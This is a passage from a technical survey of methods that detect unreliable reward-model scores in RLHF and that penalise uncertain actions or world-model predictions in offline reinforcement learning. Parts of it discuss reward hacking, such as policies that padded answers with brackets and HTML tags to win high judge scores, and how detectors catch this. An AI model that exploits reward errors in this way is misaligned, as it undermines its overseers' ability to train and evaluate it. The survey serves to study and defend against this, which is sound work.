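which counts distance in units of ordinary variation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compute it relative to responses from the model before reward training, using a reward model designed to discard information irrelevant to preferences. If the features follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ has a known distribution, and the method flags a response when an ordinary one would be that far out less than 1% of the time. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses stood out clearly as outliers. GPT-4 decided which responses counted as hacked, so the result depends on its judgement.

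Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, learn what is typical instead of assuming a normal distribution. They train a small network $P$ to reproduce the reward model's internal features $T$ on ordinary responses, and use its error $\alpha = \lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$ to measure how atypical a new response is. They tested this by sampling up to 512 answers to each grade-school maths problem and keeping the highest-scoring one. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. When they subtracted a multiple of $\alpha$ from the score, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

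On a harder and less familiar set of reasoning problems, the final accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 22.1% with $\alpha$ alone and 11.0% with both. The detector evidently helped, but the result mostly suggests that typical answers were better than the ones this reward model scored highly. It doesn't show that $\alpha$ can identify which unusual answers the reward model has scored wrongly. Any measure of distance flags an unusually good answer as suspect and misses a familiar kind of answer with a wrong score.

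Distance in feature space is also uninformative if the network maps different inputs to the same point, a fault called feature collapse. The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu, Padhy and colleagues uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each layer can distort distances, so that inputs far from the training data stay far away inside the network. It also replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from its data.

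Xu and colleagues apply SNGP to pairs of responses. The network turns a pair into a vector $h$, and a fixed random matrix $W$ and vector $b$ turn that into $D_r$ wave-like features:

$$\phi(h)=\sqrt{2\sigma_k^2/D_r}\,\cos(Wh+b).$$

The scale $\sigma_k$ is a constant. Two pairs have similar features only if they are close together in the network. After training, one more pass over the data records which features it has covered, and the uncertainty of a new pair follows:

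$$S^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top S\,\phi}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the predicted preference on training pair $i$, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The model divides its raw prediction $g$ by $u$. If $g=2$, it predicts an 88% preference when $u=1$ and 81% when $u=1.4$. The larger $u$ lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change the predicted winner.

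SNGP needs only one model and one pass per input. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, rates it as comparable to an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs. According to the survey, SNGP doesn't capture the uncertainty between very different solutions that fit the data equally well, which an ensemble can partly reveal. Like the Bayesian layer, SNGP cannot detect wrong labels on familiar inputs.

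### Small margins and a judge's own confidence

The detector that takes the least compute is the margin between two scores, $|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)|$. If the margin is close to zero, a small error in either score would reverse the order, which is a good reason to distrust it. Some targeted penalties are based on how much error is needed to reverse a preference.

A small margin often reflects aleatoric uncertainty, though, as when two answers are equally good, and a review spent on such a pair is mostly wasted. Xu and colleagues use $u$ instead of the margin for this reason. The opposite failure is more serious. The policies that learned to write excess brackets and HTML tags got high scores from their judge, and a high score gives a large margin over an ordinary answer. A gate based on margins would pass such responses. *RewardUQ* combines margin and uncertainty by counting a comparison as confident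 only if

$$|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)| > \beta\,(u_1+u_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the uncertainties of the two scores and $\beta$ here sets the width of the confidence intervals.

A language model acting as a judge can report its own confidence. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), the judge gives a range $[a,b]$ on a scale from 1 to 100 instead of a single score. Treating every value in the range as equally likely gives a variance of $(b-a)^2/12$, so a range from 60 to 72 has a variance of 12. The judge is prompted to represent a diverse population and widen the range where people would disagree, so the width is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The experiment defines the true reward as the midpoint of the range, so it can't show whether wider ranges tend to have larger errors.

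Asking the judge more than once tests its consistency. *SCOPE* (2026) presents each pair of responses in both orders and combines the two answers. Suppose the judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 10% when it comes second. The average is 50%, which correctly indicates no preference, because the judge was responding to position. Swapping the order would not remove a preference for long answers or for the judge's own style.

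*SCOPE* then accepts only confident judgments, with a guaranteed upper limit on their error rate. The guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold, meaning that the order of all the cases carries no information. A policy that changes during training breaks this condition.

### Conflict between policy and reward model

All the detectors so far look only at the judge or reward model. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, compare the reward model with the policy it is about to train. For each prompt they sample several responses and compute

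$$\text{PACS}(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|,$$

where the means and standard deviations are over the responses to that prompt. Subtracting the mean also removes the offset. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 5 and log-probabilities of −10, −20, −30 and −40. D gets a conflict score of 2.9, because the policy considers it the least likely and the reward model likes it best. The other three score between 0.6 and 1.3.

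A second measure compares how the policy and the reward model rank all $N$ responses. It is $(C-D)/\tfrac12N(N-1)$, where $C$ is the number of response pairs ranked in the same order by both and $D$ is the number ranked in opposite orders. It equals 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement, and in the example it is 0. The method selects prompts where this measure is low and the average conflict score is high, and sends their responses for further feedback.

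When the policy and the reward model conflict, either one can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the policy gives a low probability to a safe response that the reward model rightly favours. In another, the reward model gives a high score to advice on hiding toxic waste because its training did not cover environmental damage. Reward training is meant to correct the first kind of conflict, but the detector flags both. It cannot flag cases where the policy and the reward model make the same mistake.

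The paper's comparison also assumes that log-probability should match reward, but under the best KL-penalised policy, a response's log-probability depends on both its reward and its probability under the reference policy. Longer responses also tend to have lower log-probabilities, so length alone can make log-probability and reward appear to conflict.

The experiments are more encouraging. For the safety task, the policy (6.9 billion parameters) and the reward model (one billion) were trained on mostly different categories of harm, so each had gaps. A larger reward model or GPT-4o, used in place of people, then provided extra labels for either high-conflict responses or the same number of randomly chosen ones. The reward model was retrained on these labels, and the policy was retrained using the new reward model.

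With GPT-4o's labels and the strictest conflict threshold, average harm scores (lower is safer) were 3.92 without extra labels, −1.46 with random selection and −3.53 with conflict selection. On a helpfulness task, the corresponding scores (higher is better) were −2.32, 1.06 and 3.31. Conflict selection beat random selection in all twelve comparisons.

A stricter threshold selects fewer responses, yet the randomly chosen sets also gave better results as they shrank, with the harm score falling from 2.04 to −1.46. This is hard to explain, but something other than the choice of examples must have changed between thresholds. The comparisons at equal thresholds are more convincing, but they measure the benefit of extra labels, not how well conflict ranks reward errors.

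### Tests of uncertainty against error

Early results were mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that ensemble disagreement predicted error moderately well on synthetic data, and better with larger ensembles. On real human comparisons, using this disagreement to choose which examples to label brought no significant improvement.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They used datasets with a numerical rating for each response, which avoids the offset problem, and measured each method's error on the half of the test responses where it was most confident. Their own method predicts a range of ratings for each response, adjusts the ranges on held-out data to cover the true rating 90% of the time, and uses the width of each range as its measure of uncertainty. The table shows mean squared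 errors.

| Dataset | Random half | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | Standard conformal intervals | Pan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.544 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 | 1.345 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.159 | 0.013 |

Standard conformal intervals have the right coverage on average but barely beat choosing a random half, so correct average coverage doesn't guarantee good ranking. On a different measure, mean absolute error, another interval method did worse than random on the safety data (0.305 against 0.206). Each method also makes its own predictions, so some differences between columns may reflect better predictions rather than better ranking. The test responses came from the same datasets as the training data, whereas a policy in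 training would produce new kinds of response.

Xu and colleagues trained SNGP on 6,766 comparisons and tested it on less familiar data from two benchmarks, with 2,985 and 11,943 pairs. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on both ($p < 10^{-29}$ and $p < 10^{-136}$). With so many pairs, these p-values rule out chance but don't measure how strong the relationship is. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge raised accuracy more than sending the same number at random.

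*RewardUQ* compared four methods (small output networks, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer) across three training datasets and models with up to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small output networks on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method, and methods that keep the language model frozen improved a lot when that model had already been trained as a reward model.

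The four methods differed little in calibration error, which was usually below 0.10. The paper's main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, which are the errors a gate would let through. Larger models improved less on this score than expected from their accuracy, because they were more often overconfident.

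## Penalising poorly covered actions in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the system can use uncertainty estimates to subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value before choosing one, with larger penalties for actions that have fewer records. The policy then picks a rarely tried action only if its estimated value before the penalty is much higher than that of a well-tried one. Because the penalty applies directly to the learned values, this approach doesn't need a learned model of the environment.

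### Subtracting the uncertainty

A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation, because the policy's choice and the error in the estimate come from the same data. Uneven coverage makes it worse, since the least-tried actions have the largest errors and are the most likely to have the highest estimate by chance.

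Their remedy, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of a task. At each step $h$ it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$, and picks the action with the highest result:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s,a\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

The hat on the expectation marks an estimate from the data. The value at each step depends on the penalised values at the next, so the policy also avoids actions that lead to states where every option is poorly understood. Offline methods subtract the penalty, but systems that can experiment often add the same quantity as a bonus to encourage them to try unfamiliar actions.

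The guarantee requires that, with high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues give a formula for such a penalty. The formula has the same form as the uncertainty from a Bayesian last layer. If every state–action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to a constant divided by $\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair appears in the records.

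Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Action A has 400 trials with a mean of 0.60, and action B has 4 trials with a mean of 0.80. A reward in this range has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of the mean over $n$ trials is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Using this limit as the penalty takes 0.025 off A and 0.25 off B, which puts A ahead by 0.575 to 0.55. A constant penalty of 0.1 gives 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B, so B still ranks higher, as it would with any constant penalty.

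B would narrowly win with a fifth trial and the same mean. If the coefficient were doubled, B would need 17 trials instead of five.

### Why only the best policy's path matters

If the penalties do cover the errors, the value lost by following the learned policy $\hat\pi$ instead of the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\mid s_1=s\big],$$

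where $H$ is the number of steps. The average on the right runs over the states and actions that the best policy would go through. Uncertainty about everything else drops out, which is surprising, because the algorithm doesn't know which path is best.

A single decision shows why. Let $q$ be an action's true value, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the chosen one. Then

$$q(\hat a)\ \ge\ \text{score}(\hat a)\ \ge\ \text{score}(a^*)\ \ge\ q(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*).$$

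The first step holds because a penalised score never exceeds the true value, and the second because the policy chose $\hat a$. In the last step, the estimate for the best action may be too low by $\Gamma(a^*)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. Without the penalty, the same reasoning allows a loss of $\Gamma(a^*)+\Gamma(\hat a)$, and $\hat a$ may be the action with the least certain estimate. A constant penalty doesn't change which action the policy chooses, so it has this weaker guarantee too.

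In the example, the loss is at most 0.05 if A is the best action and at most 0.5 if B is. Plenty of data on the best action supports a good decision even if the records contain almost nothing about the others.

Penalising poorly covered actions changes how much data coverage a developer has to assume. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, order the usual assumptions by strength. The strongest requires records of every state–action pair that any policy could reach, while the weakest requires only that the records cover what one optimal policy would do. If they cover that policy well, the loss in Jin and colleagues' linear setting shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded trajectories, and no method can do much better. The penalty can't supply information that the records lack, so Steier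 (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises developers to estimate coverage first and hold back the new policy if coverage is poor.

The theorem also assumes that the recorded rewards come from the task the developer wants to solve. If a proxy reward consistently overrates an action that appears 400 times in the records, the penalty on that action is tiny and the policy will probably choose it. Pessimism of this kind protects against errors caused by too little data, but a reward can remain faulty however much data is collected.

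### From one coefficient to learned weights

Counting visits doesn't work for a robot whose joint angles never repeat exactly. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), published in 2020, gets by without an explicit estimate of uncertainty. It pushes down the values of actions that the current policy $\pi$ favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ACL-QL*, write its training loss essentially as

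$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big],$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour that produced the data. Ignoring sampling error, the effect is to subtract $\alpha\,(\pi(a|s)/\pi_b(a|s)-1)$ from each value. With $\alpha=1$, an action that the policy takes half the time and the data 5% of the time loses 9 points. If the data also contain it half the time, it loses nothing.

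The deduction varies between actions, but one coefficient sets its scale for all of them, much as one $\beta$ does in a KL penalty. The deduction also depends on an action's share of the records rather than its count, so an action that makes up 5% of 100 records gets the same deduction as one that makes up 5% of 100,000, although the value of the second is far better known.

CQL was often too cautious. Wu and colleagues ran it with $\alpha$ set to 1, 10 and 20 on a simulated running robot. The most cautious setting earned higher returns when the data came from an expert, and lower returns when the data came from random behaviour. This is to be expected, because staying close to the behaviour in the data only helps if that behaviour is good. A developer who doesn't know the quality of the data therefore can't tell which setting to use.

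ACL-QL replaces $\alpha$ with two learned weights for each state–action pair, one for pushing values down and one for pushing them up. The weights follow a quality score between 0 and 1. For a recorded action, the score averages the immediate reward and the total return that followed, each rescaled to that range. For a new action at distance $d$ from a recorded one with score $m$, it is

$$m_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12\big(m-\tfrac12 d+1\big).$$

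If the recorded action scores 0.8, a new action at distance 0.4 also scores 0.8, and one at distance 2 scores 0.4. Lower scores lead to more caution. Further training terms aim to keep each learned value between the unpenalised value and the value CQL would give, so that the method is no more cautious than CQL.

ACL-QL was a step towards targeted caution, and Wu and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for the time. However, its quality score combines how familiar an action is with how well it seemed to turn out. A lucky trial gets a high score, so the method might penalise an action like B only lightly. If the reward overrates some behaviour, the method would also penalise that behaviour less.

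### Distance and disagreement

Two methods from 2026 set caution by uncertainty alone. Both extend implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values without ever evaluating an unrecorded action. IQL sets the value of a state to an expectile of the values of the actions recorded there. The expectile $e$ at level $\tau$ balances the average amounts by which values $X$ fall above and below it:

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\max(X-e,0)]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(e-X,0)].$$

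If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10, the expectile is 5 at $\tau=0.5$ and 9 at $\tau=0.9$. Raising $\tau$ from 0.5 therefore moves the expectile from the average value of the recorded actions towards the highest. Standard IQL uses the same $\tau$ everywhere.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, keeps that level and changes the rewards. The method, geometric pessimism, measures the average distance from each recorded state–action pair to its ten nearest neighbours. The densest 30% of pairs get no penalty. Beyond that cutoff, the penalty grows slightly faster than the distance past it, so tripling that distance makes the penalty about four times as large. Because the cutoff is a quantile, the method penalises 70% of the pairs even in a dataset with good coverage throughout.

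The method computes all penalties before training starts, which keeps it fast, but only recorded pairs get a penalty. In practice, the method penalises rare actions in the records. It does not measure how far the policy's new actions lie from the data, although the paper's theoretical argument is about such unseen pairs.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, adjusts the expectile instead. UNIQ trains three value networks at each of three levels and takes the standard deviation among the three at level 0.7 as the uncertainty of a state. It divides this by a typical prediction error, the one that 90% of held-out records stay below, to get a ratio $u(s)$. The level is then

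$$\tau(s)=0.5+\frac{\tau_{\max}-0.5}{1+e^{5(u(s)-1)}}.$$

With $\tau_{\max}=0.9$, the level is 0.87 when $u=0.5$, 0.70 when $u=1$ and 0.50 when $u=2$. Dividing by a common error makes the scale comparable between tasks, but it can't change which states rank as most uncertain. The level is also set per state, so it doesn't distinguish an often tried action from a rarely tried one in the same state.

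UNIQ also keeps a global pessimistic term. When it updates the value of an action, it subtracts $\kappa$ times the disagreement from the value of the next state. The amount subtracted varies from state to state, but Upadhyay sets a single $\kappa$ for each task, using 0 for two tasks and 0.5 for the other seven.

### Benchmark results

D4RL, the standard benchmark, provides fixed datasets from simulated robots and other tasks. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Both papers include the three "medium-replay" datasets, which contain everything a robot did while it learned to move moderately well. These datasets mix good and bad behaviour and cover some actions better than others, so they should suit methods that penalise only poorly covered actions. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations where the source reports them.

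| Robot | IQL, Wanjari's runs | Geometric pessimism | IQL, published scores used by Upadhyay | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 42.5 ± 3.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Hopper | 80.1 ± 21.8 | 98.9 ± 5.3 | 97.4 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 80.2 ± 17.9 | 82.1 ± 13.4 | 82.2 | 89.4 |

Geometric pessimism made a clear difference only on Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls over easily. It gained almost 19 points there, but this depends heavily on plain IQL doing badly in Wanjari's five runs, since IQL scored 97.4 in the published results. The smaller spread between runs is still encouraging, because a method that fails less often is useful even if its best runs are no better.

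Wanjari also applied the method to hospital records of patients with sepsis, where each action is one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Geometric pessimism matched the clinicians' final decisions more often than IQL (86% against 75%), but matched their decisions less often overall (64% against 69%). Its learned values were higher for its own choices than for the clinicians', but these are the values the penalty is meant to correct. None of these measures shows that patients would do better. The agreement on final decisions includes patients who died as well as those who recovered.

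UNIQ beat the published IQL scores on all nine locomotion tasks, by 0.1 to 8.1 points, and averaged 85.2 against IQL's 81.6. EDAC, an older method that trains a large ensemble of value networks and penalises their disagreement, averaged 92.9 but used about ten times the memory. ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two value networks, averaged 89.7. Penalising disagreement can evidently work very well, but so can carefully tuning a simpler method.

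It is harder to say how much of UNIQ's gain comes from adapting the expectile. Upadhyay tested variants on four tasks, with one run each. At $\kappa=1$, the adaptive version averaged 48.0 and a version with a fixed expectile averaged 49.1. Changing $\kappa$ had a much larger effect, with the average falling from 57.7 at $\kappa=0$ to 45.3 at $\kappa=2$. Setting $\kappa$ separately for each task gave 59.4. A version with only one network per level, which has no disagreement and therefore no adaptive caution, averaged 59.1.

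The design may explain this. The main version of the algorithm uses the adaptive value $V(s)$ only in the weights $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$, which determine how strongly the policy imitates each recorded action. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much differences in value count. Lowering $V(s)$ multiplies every weight in that state by the same factor, so the state counts for more in training but the ranking of its actions stays the same. An appendix describes a variant in which the adaptive level also affects the value targets.

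The variant tests are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Full UNIQ scored 59.3 on Hopper's medium-replay data in the single run, but averaged 101.6 over three runs that supposedly include it. The other two runs would have to average about 123, which is higher than any score in the paper's comparison. The variant tests probably used different settings, such as shorter training, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

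### Pessimism and the amount of data

A simulation with known true values gives a cleaner test. Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, built a task with four actions. The policy that generated the data took the fourth action only 3% of the time, and that action was also the worst on average. A Gaussian process estimated a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each action's value. Two policies used this same fitted model and differed only in how they chose an action. One chose the action with the highest $\mu$, and the other chose the action with the highest $\mu-0.75\sigma$.

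The table shows averages over 30 simulations. The loss is the gap in true value between the best action and the chosen one.

| Recorded steps | Expected trials of the fourth action | Policy chose it, no penalty | Policy chose it, with penalty | Loss, no penalty | Loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 49.2% | 23.2% | 0.118 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 43.2% | 23.0% | 0.105 | 0.063 |
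| 80 | 2.4 | 29.3% | 13.1% | 0.075 | 0.041 |
| 120 | 3.6 | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| 170 | 5.1 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.009 |

The pessimism penalty helped most when data was scarce, as one would expect if it corrects errors caused by a lack of data. Its gain shrank from 0.053 at 30 steps to 0.004 at 170, mostly because there was less loss left to prevent. The proportion of the loss it removed fell less steeply, from 45% at 30 steps to 30% at 170, after reaching 56% at 120.

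The set-up favours pessimism in two ways. First, the model assumes that an untried action is worth 0, while the four actions are worth between about −0.22 and −0.45 on average. Unfamiliar actions therefore look attractive by default, and a model with a lower starting value would need less correction. Second, the rare action is usually a bad one, so avoiding it is usually right. The experiment also can't measure what pessimism contributes during training, because both policies learned from targets that already included a penalty.

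### What the benchmarks leave untested

D4RL's locomotion tasks score a policy with the same reward function that produced the recorded rewards, so the only errors a method has to handle come from limited data. A penalty based on coverage could do very well on these tasks and still give no protection against a reward that is wrong in situations the data covers well. Testing for that protection would require training a policy on deliberately corrupted rewards and scoring it with the correct ones.

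The scores also don't show which actions a method penalised. A method that penalises overvalued actions can reach the same average score as one that penalises every action mildly. Benchmarks could report a capture rate, the share of badly overestimated actions that received a large penalty, since a simulator can be used to calculate what those actions are worth. They could also hold the average penalty fixed and vary only how a method distributes it. Otherwise, a better score may come from a better average penalty, which a developer could have got by tuning one coefficient.

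Pessimism also tends to reject good actions that are rare in the data. In a hospital, the best treatment might be a new one that few patients have received. The error bound allows a large loss in that case because the records barely cover the best policy's path. A method that learns only from the records cannot distinguish this treatment from a bad one that did well by chance, so the hospital would have to collect more data on it.

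## Penalising or cutting off uncertain predictions of a learned world model

Model-based methods let a system that cannot experiment in the real world experiment in a learned model of it. They first fit a world model to the records. This model is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. The policy then acts inside the model and learns from the imagined trajectories, or rollouts, usually mixed with real data. If the records show a robot running fast in a straight line and turning slowly, the model may predict fairly well what happens in a fast turn, even though nobody recorded one. A world model therefore gives the policy some room to go beyond the records, whereas penalties on poorly covered actions keep it close to them.

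Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest in the model, even when the high score comes from the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that leaning far forward makes the robot faster, when it actually makes the robot fall over, the policy learns to lean. Errors also compound, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for the one-legged Hopper robot in a learned model without a safeguard. The policy's average return was 3,656 in the model and 2,810 in the simulator the model was supposed to imitate.

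### A halting state and a graded penalty

Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for later work. MOReL uses a hard gate. It trains four models from different random starting weights and measures their disagreement about a state–action pair as the largest distance between any two predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert.$$

State-action pairs whose uncertainty is above a threshold count as unknown. A rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to an artificial state, HALT, which gives a low reward and has no exit. Known pairs keep their ordinary reward.

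Apart from terms that shrink with more data and better planning, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is 0.90 if that happens after 10 steps and 0.007 if it happens after 500. As in pessimistic value iteration, gaps in the data away from the best policy's path do no harm.

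Kidambi and colleagues also varied the threshold on Hopper, expressing it as a multiple of the largest disagreement on any recorded pair. The reward for HALT was zero in this test.

| Threshold | Return in the gated model | Return in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No gate | 3,656 | 2,810 |

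Strict thresholds lead to underestimates of the policy's performance and make training harder because many rollouts end abruptly. If the threshold is too loose, the policy can exploit the model. The best threshold was the largest disagreement between the models found in the data.

A reward of zero for HALT was low enough in Hopper because the agent earns positive rewards for moving forward and loses them by stopping early. In a task where every step gives a reward of −1, a HALT state worth zero would attract the policy to unknown states, so HALT would need a negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends uncertain rollouts with zero future reward, and shows that this amounts to planning in a MOReL-style model.

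MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed at the same time, subtracts a graded penalty at every step instead:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F.$$

Each model in the ensemble predicts a range of next states, and $\Sigma_i$ describes how wide that range is. The penalty uses the widest.

The justification starts from the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. This gap is a discounted sum, over the imagined steps, of how much each faulty prediction changes the value of the next state. If $\lambda u$ is at least as large as that change at every step, the penalised return can't exceed the real one. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

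$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_\pi\big\{\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the real return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that $\pi$ meets in the model. The policy may leave the data as long as the gain is worth the uncertainty.

In practice nobody can check that $u$ is large enough, so developers tune $\lambda$. The predicted range also includes real randomness in the environment, so MOPO can penalise an action for having random outcomes even when the model predicts their distribution accurately. This confuses aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

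Yu and colleagues tested MOPO by rewarding a simulated cheetah for jumping when its records showed only running. The best recorded trajectory would have scored 1,809 under that reward. MOPO averaged 4,017, while the same method without the penalty averaged −981 and varied enormously between runs. On a running task, which the records covered much better, the penalty hardly changed the average (6,406 with it and 6,409 without) but made the results more consistent. MOPO failed to teach an ant-like robot to run at a right angle to the direction it ran in the records.

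On 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, although MOPO scored higher on all four HalfCheetah datasets. MOReL's higher average doesn't show that hard gates are better, because the two methods also used different training algorithms, and MOReL planned up to 400 or 500 steps ahead while MOPO's rollouts lasted one or five steps.

### One trajectory under each rule

Suppose a robot can stay on a familiar path for five steps, earning 1 point with an uncertainty of 0.1 at each step. Or it can jump a gap at the third step and earn more on the other side. The table shows how both methods treat the jump, using the same uncertainty figures and ignoring discounting.

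| Step | Imagined reward | Uncertainty | MOReL, threshold 0.5 | MOPO, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 (jump) | 4 | 0.9 | −10, then HALT | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | none | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 | none | 3.8 |
| Total | 14 | | −8 | 11.2 |

The familiar path scores 5 under MOReL and 4 under MOPO, so MOReL stays on the path. MOPO jumps, and would do so unless $\lambda$ exceeded 10.

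If the robot can clear the gap, MOReL gives up 9 points. Yu and colleagues mention that a graded penalty avoids this kind of loss by letting the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. But if the robot falls, MOPO has trained a policy that falls. The low uncertainty at steps 4 and 5 doesn't help, because the models agree only about what would happen after a landing the robot never makes. The penalty at the jump has to cover all the reward lost afterwards, which is why $\lambda$ must be very large in theory.

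Another option is to end the rollout where the uncertainty crosses the threshold and subtract nothing. Training then uses the value function to estimate the rewards that would have followed. If the rollout keeps the jump, it is worth $1+1+4$ plus the estimated value of the landing state. An estimate of 8 brings the total back to 14, and an estimate of 30 makes the jump look even better than before. The cutoff stops later model errors from accumulating, but it depends entirely on the value estimate at the cut.

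### The edge-of-reach problem

MOPO and many of its successors end every rollout after a few steps anyway, to keep model errors from compounding. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) eliminated model errors by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, and changed nothing else. Scores fell, though they should have improved or at least held steady.

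The table gives D4RL scores averaged over three datasets per robot. MOBILE is a leading penalty method from 2023, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

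If the learned model were perfect, every penalty on model uncertainty would be zero, so methods that differ from MOBILE only in their penalties would get the same results as MOBILE.

The cause lies at the ends of the rollouts, which start from recorded states and last $k$ steps. The policy can reach some states only on the last step. Training uses the value of such an edge-of-reach state in the target for the step before, but never corrects that value because no rollout continues from there.

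Suppose edge state B is worth 5, but the value network, which has not been trained on B, estimates 50. State A, one step earlier, gets a target of $1+0.99\times50=50.5$, and the policy starts moving towards B. Raising the value of A will often raise the network's estimate for similar states such as B, which raises A again. This is the same problem as the overvalued treatment in offline learning, except that the network overvalues a state that no rollout continues from rather than an action that nobody tried.

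The evidence for this explanation is good. The learned values grew so large that they would have required rewards of around $10^8$, yet the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also reproduced the failure with a point moving on a plane, using 10-step rollouts and 30-step episodes. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary state at the edge regardless of reward. Correcting the values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of states, solved the problem completely.

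A gate on model error can't detect this failure, because the model predicts the next state exactly and the mistake is in the value attached to that state. According to Sims and colleagues, earlier penalties helped partly by accident. Model uncertainty rises with distance from the data, and edge-of-reach states also tend to be far from the data, so the penalties often applied to them. This protection weakens as models improve, so a developer who upgrades the world model and keeps the old safeguard could end up with a much worse policy.

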